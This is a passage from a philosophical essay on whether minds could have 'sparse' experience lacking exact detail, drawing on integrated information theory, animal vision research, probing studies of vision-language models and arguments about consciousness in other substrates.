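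IIT also has an account of why visual experience feels spread out. Imagine five units in a row, each connected in both directions to its neighbours. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) explains that an unbroken stretch of units contributes as a whole to the causal structure, because splitting it would cut a connection. The first and third units don't contribute as a pair, because they aren't directly connected. The row has fifteen unbroken stretches, from single units up to the whole row. In a two-dimensional grid, the unbroken groups overlap in the same pattern as the regions we can pick out in our visual field, and IIT matches each group to a region.

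Grasso and colleagues call these regions "spots". Each spot contains smaller ones, lies within larger ones and overlaps its neighbours. They write that if neighbouring spots didn't connect in this way, the spots would feel unrelated, "at no definite distance from one another". Similarly, they say that without such connections, moments in time would feel as though they came at no definite interval.

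Grasso and colleagues' account fits some of the experiences Yetter-Chappell describes better than others. They are explaining what makes space feel extended, and they think that without any spatial structure, colours would seem superimposed on one another, more like odours. That fits Yetter-Chappell's suggestion that a creature might register only whether a colour is present, as we register the smell of bread. It fits less well with a tree that seems to be in space but nowhere in particular, because on their account removing all the relations between places also removes the feeling of space.

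IIT is less helpful on colour and shape. Grasso and colleagues accept that we can't break down the redness of red by introspection, and their proposal for colour is speculative. They are still developing their account of objects, in which seeing an object combines a particular configuration of features with a general concept, as when a mark looks like this *s* and also like an S. If every visible object needs a particular configuration, nobody could see a letter without seeing some specific form. That would also count against anyone being able to see Berkeley's triangle, which has no particular shape.

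Sparse experience could be compatible with IIT's basic principles, even though they describe every experience as "specific" and "definite". Barrett and colleagues explain that an experience is specific if it rules out other experiences the system could have had, and definite if no overlapping experience with more or less content exists alongside it. An experience of red with no exact shade could meet both conditions.

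IIT allows for very simple minds. *Consciousness* (2014) accepts that even a light sensor connected to a one-bit memory could have a trace of experience. Such an experience would have very little content, but it wouldn't necessarily leave any details open. Barrett and colleagues point out that IIT's central measure, Φ, isn't well defined for real physical systems and that nobody has computed it for one, so we can't use IIT to check a real candidate.

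### Animals with coarse eyes

Animals differ in how much visual detail they see. Biologists measure acuity in cycles per degree, the number of pairs of black and white stripes an animal can distinguish within one degree of its visual field. Duke Today's *Details That Look Sharp to People May be Blurry to Their Pets* (2018) reports that a comparison of about 600 species found a 10,000-fold difference between the sharpest eyes and the blurriest. Humans are near the top, at about 60 cycles per degree. Most insects see no more than one, and a person who sees fewer than ten is legally blind.

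The table adds figures from *Ecological and morphological correlates of visual acuity in birds*, *Quantifying visual acuity in Heliconius butterflies* and *Mantis shrimp identify an object by its shape rather than its color*. The last column converts each figure into the width of the narrowest pair of stripes the animal could make out from a metre away.

| Animal | Cycles per degree | Narrowest pair of stripes at one metre |
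|---|---|---|
| Wedge-tailed eagle | 140 | 0.12 mm |
| Human | 60 | 0.3 mm |
| Anna's hummingbird | 4.6 | 4 mm |
| Mantis shrimp (*Gonodactylus chiragra*) | 0.8 | 22 mm |
| *Heliconius* butterfly | 0.49 | 36 mm |

An eye's acuity limits what the brain can learn from it. The paper on *toBeeView*, a program that simulates the images in animals' eyes, points out that later processing can't recover information the eye failed to sample. But coarse eyes don't by themselves make an animal's experience sparse, because a butterfly might see a mosaic of a few large patches, each with a definite shade.

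Simulations of animal vision can be misleading here. The Caves Lab's software *AcuityView* removes from a photograph whatever detail an animal couldn't resolve. Every pixel in the resulting blurred picture still has an exact colour, so the picture couldn't depict sparse experience even if the animal had it. The software's makers say that it shows the information available to the animal, not what the animal perceives. Eleanor Caves, who led the comparison of species, also told Duke Today that brains may sharpen edges after the information leaves the eye.

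Even visual acuity can be hard to measure. *Sex differences in behavioural and anatomical estimates of visual acuity* notes that estimates based on the spacing of cells in the retina sometimes differ from those based on behaviour.

In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) divide the richness of visual experience into three components. Bandwidth is how much an animal experiences at once, acuity is how many small differences it can detect, and categorisation power is its ability to sort what it sees into general kinds. Together, these components can help identify animals that might have sparse experience, though none of them measures sparseness. An animal with low acuity and weak categorisation might just see large, exact patches. An animal with low acuity and strong categorisation would be a better candidate for sparse experience, because it could register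 that something was red or triangular without registering the exact shade or shape.

Researchers would first have to establish that the animal sees the object consciously. People with blindsight, a result of brain damage, can use visual information about objects they say they can't see. *Octopus consciousness* similarly warns that rich senses don't automatically produce rich perception, and that what an animal senses may never reach consciousness.

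Birch and colleagues suggest one test based on learning. A tone sounds, and a second later a puff of air hits the eye. There is evidence that people learn to connect the two only if they consciously experience both and how they are related in time. An animal that learned to connect a red light with a later puff would therefore provide some evidence that it saw the light consciously. But the test wouldn't show how detailed that experience was, because the animal could learn the connection equally well whether the light looked like a specific shade of red to it or just red.

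### The mantis shrimp

The mantis shrimp shows the risk of inferring experience from receptors. Wang and Marshall (2025), in *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system*, report that mantis shrimp have up to twelve classes of colour receptor, while most animals have between two and four. Even so, they need a difference of 15 to 25 nanometres in wavelength to tell two lights apart, compared with 1 to 8 for humans and 5 to 20 for honeybees.

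Human colour vision compares the signals from different types of receptor. A small change in wavelength changes the balance between these signals, so three types are enough to distinguish a great many hues. According to the "barcode" hypothesis, mantis shrimp instead recognise a colour by which of their twelve receptor classes respond, without comparing the signals. This would be quick, but it would distinguish colours less finely.

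In *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans* (2022), Streets, England and Marshall tested a prediction of this hypothesis. Pale colours and greys activate the twelve receptor classes in similar patterns, so a mantis shrimp that relied only on the barcode should confuse them. But animals trained to take food from coloured cable ties could tell pale red, orange, green and blue from grey. Wang and Marshall then ran a similar test under coloured light. The animals still told colours from greys under red and green light, but struggled under blue. Wang and Marshall conclude that mantis shrimp combine the barcode with comparisons between receptors. Streets and colleagues say it remains unclear why so many receptors produce such poor discrimination.

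If a mantis shrimp recognises colours only by a barcode-like pattern of receptor responses, it might see a broad band of colour with no shade within it, or it might equally see twelve exact colours. It would confuse the same lights in either case.

The mantis shrimp's twelve classes of colour receptor are in a narrow band across the middle of each eye, and the animal sweeps this band over whatever it is examining. The regions above and below detect brightness and the polarisation of light. So at any moment it gets detailed colour information from only a thin strip of the scene. The rest might look grey to it, keep colours from an earlier sweep, or look coloured without looking any particular colour. These are much the same options as for Yetter-Chappell's water bottle, but a mantis shrimp can't describe what it sees.

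### Sparse codes in machines

Yetter-Chappell thinks artificial minds would have even more potential for sparse experience, because engineers could change any part of their architecture. Computer vision systems start with pixels and build up representations of objects, stored as vectors, or lists of numbers. As Yetter-Chappell describes it, a vector might specify that an object is {red, round, smooth}, or {red, round}, or just {red}. A system might place the object in the top right quadrant of the scene or only in the right half. It might even encode something as human-shaped without encoding any particular arrangement of features.

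In a real neural network, every position in a vector holds a number, and a zero is as exact as any other number. The network leaves an object's shade of red unspecified only if its numbers would be the same for every shade. Researchers often test whether a network represents a property by training a simple classifier to recover it from the numbers. If the classifier fails, the property may be missing, or the network may store it in a form the classifier can't read.

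Recent tests of this kind show that vision-language models encode location differently from stage to stage. In these models, a vision encoder turns small patches of an image into vectors, which a language model uses to answer questions. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes classifiers trained at each layer of several models to recover each patch's position in the image. The classifiers succeeded in the early layers of the vision encoder but mostly failed by the last ones. In the language model, they did poorly at first and then much better, peaking around layer 7 in one model and layers 12 and 13 in two others.

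The system still had information about position in between. The patches arrived in order, and the vectors for the four corners of the image stood out, which was apparently enough for the language model to infer where each row ended. So one stage of a system can lack a detail that the system as a whole retains. To predict whether such a system would have sparse experience, we'd need to know which stage, if any, its experience depended on, and the theories disagree about this.

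Models also encode different kinds of spatial information at once. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in experiments with rows of coloured squares, the vision encoder represented both where each square was in the image and where it came in the row. A system that represented only the order would know that a green square was between a red one and a blue one, but not how far apart they were. That would be a sparse representation of place, but these encoders have both kinds of information.

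*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes how a model can turn an exact position into a rough one. The model attaches a "spatial ID", based on a patch's place in the image grid, to the word for the object there, then uses the horizontal part of this ID to answer "left" or "right". The answer is as coarse as Yetter-Chappell's half of the scene, but the spatial ID is finer. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) traces a similar route in language models, from the evidence about objects' positions to the part of the question that uses it.

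These experiments concern location, so shape would need its own test. Researchers could check whether a classifier can recover that a figure is a triangle but can't recover its proportions from any stage of the network. If so, the network would represent the figure as a triangle without representing it as equilateral, isosceles or scalene.

Even this would leave Yetter-Chappell's main claim open, as she recognises. She calls it "almost trivial" that a computer could have sparse representations, since the words "a man walks into a bar" are already one. It would be surprising if a machine had a sensory experience of a human shape that was no particular human shape. Machine code is easy to edit, which makes sparse representations more likely, but how much this helps to produce sparse experience depends on the theory of consciousness. For a representationalist, removing the shade from a conscious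 perceptual state would remove it from the experience. On Rosenthal's theory, an engineer would have to edit the system's thoughts about its own states. On IIT, rewriting the code would matter only if it changed the causal structure of the hardware.

### Thought without senses

An artificial mind might also have no sensory experience. Turner argues that if AI can be conscious, it may not need a body or senses. The argument relies on the idea that thinking has a feel of its own. You can think that buses are yellow while picturing a yellow bus or while saying the words to yourself. Some philosophers believe these two experiences share a feel that comes from the thought rather than from the picture or the words.

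Turner needs the stronger claim that a thought could have this feel without any accompanying sensory experience. Many of the usual arguments don't establish this. For example, a spoken English sentence feels different to someone who understands English than to someone who doesn't, but both hear sounds.

Turner offers two ways to support the stronger claim. The first starts from meditators' reports of pure awareness. Turner concedes that a state with no content might not count as thinking, and suggests that people might instead be aware only of their thoughts during meditation or in a sensory deprivation tank. The second starts from Rosenthal's theory. If a thought about a sensory state is enough for experience even when the sensory state is missing, then experience doesn't depend on sensory states. Turner doesn't claim to have shown that either starting point is true.

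The argument then moves from experience without sensory experience to consciousness without sensory processing. Turner considers the objection that a brain might need sensory processing to become conscious in the first place, even if an adult could later think consciously without sensing anything, but replies that critics need to explain how this could be so. It doesn't seem mysterious, though, since a person may need to hear speech to learn a language and still be able to think in it after going deaf.

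A mind that had only thoughts could think about a triangle without thinking about its proportions, as we can. This wouldn't be the sensory sparseness that Yetter-Chappell defends. But on Rosenthal's theory, the difference between such thoughts and sparse sensory experience is less clear. If the thought "I am seeing a triangle" can be enough to make it seem to a mind that it sees one, then a mind without eyes could have the experience Berkeley couldn't imagine, of a triangle with no particular proportions. Anyone who finds this incredible has a reason to prefer Coleman's version of higher-order theory, or to reject such theories.

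### Minds made of other materials

Yetter-Chappell's argument also assumes that minds could be built quite differently from ours and still be conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, a 2026 working paper, defend a version of this assumption. Their argument has three premises:

1. The universe has contained or will contain at least a thousand species capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation.
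2. These species have substantially different chemistry.
3. Some of those with substantially different chemistry are conscious.

The first premise requires only one such species per billion galaxies, and they cite a survey in which the median scientific estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy. For the second premise, they describe many sets of amino acids that could work about as well as ours, and environments, such as clouds of sulphuric acid, where life might make much more use of silicon. The third rests on what they call the Copernican principle of consciousness. We shouldn't assume without evidence that we are privileged among sophisticated species in being conscious, just as we shouldn't assume that we are at the centre of the universe. If, say, 200 of the thousand species were conscious, it would be odd for all 200 to share our chemistry.

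Pober and Schwitzgebel accept their opponents' point that a silicon chip probably can't do everything a neuron does, because neurons depend on details such as blood flow, diffusing chemicals and the exact lengths of their fibres. So humanlike consciousness may require something very like a human brain. This doesn't undermine Yetter-Chappell's argument, which concerns minds unlike ours. It may even support it, because Pober and Schwitzgebel expect creatures with different chemistry to sense and remember differently. Sanford (2026), in *Consciousness likely not unique to earthlings, paper says*, compares this to flight, which hummingbirds, bats and insects achieve in different ways.

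Variety makes it more likely that some minds leave out details we include, but it doesn't show that any do. The argument also doesn't settle whether machines can be conscious. Pober thinks we should assume that today's computer chips can't support consciousness until we have a reason to think they can. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept that consciousness doesn't need our chemistry, we have little reason to exclude silicon in particular.

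The Copernican principle also gives us a reason not to treat human experience as the standard of full detail. Yetter-Chappell suggests that future conscious machines may find our experience "schematic and impoverished". She imagines a "Super Eagle" with extremely sharp vision. We might see two books on a desk as a certain number of millimetres apart, but surely not as an exact number of nanometres apart. The eagle might find it incredible that anyone could see the books without seeing the exact distance between them.

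If Stazicker is right that we see lengths only as falling within a range, our experience would be sparse compared with an eagle's. But this would be as hard to prove from our behaviour as it would be to prove from an owl's behaviour that its experience is sparse compared with ours.
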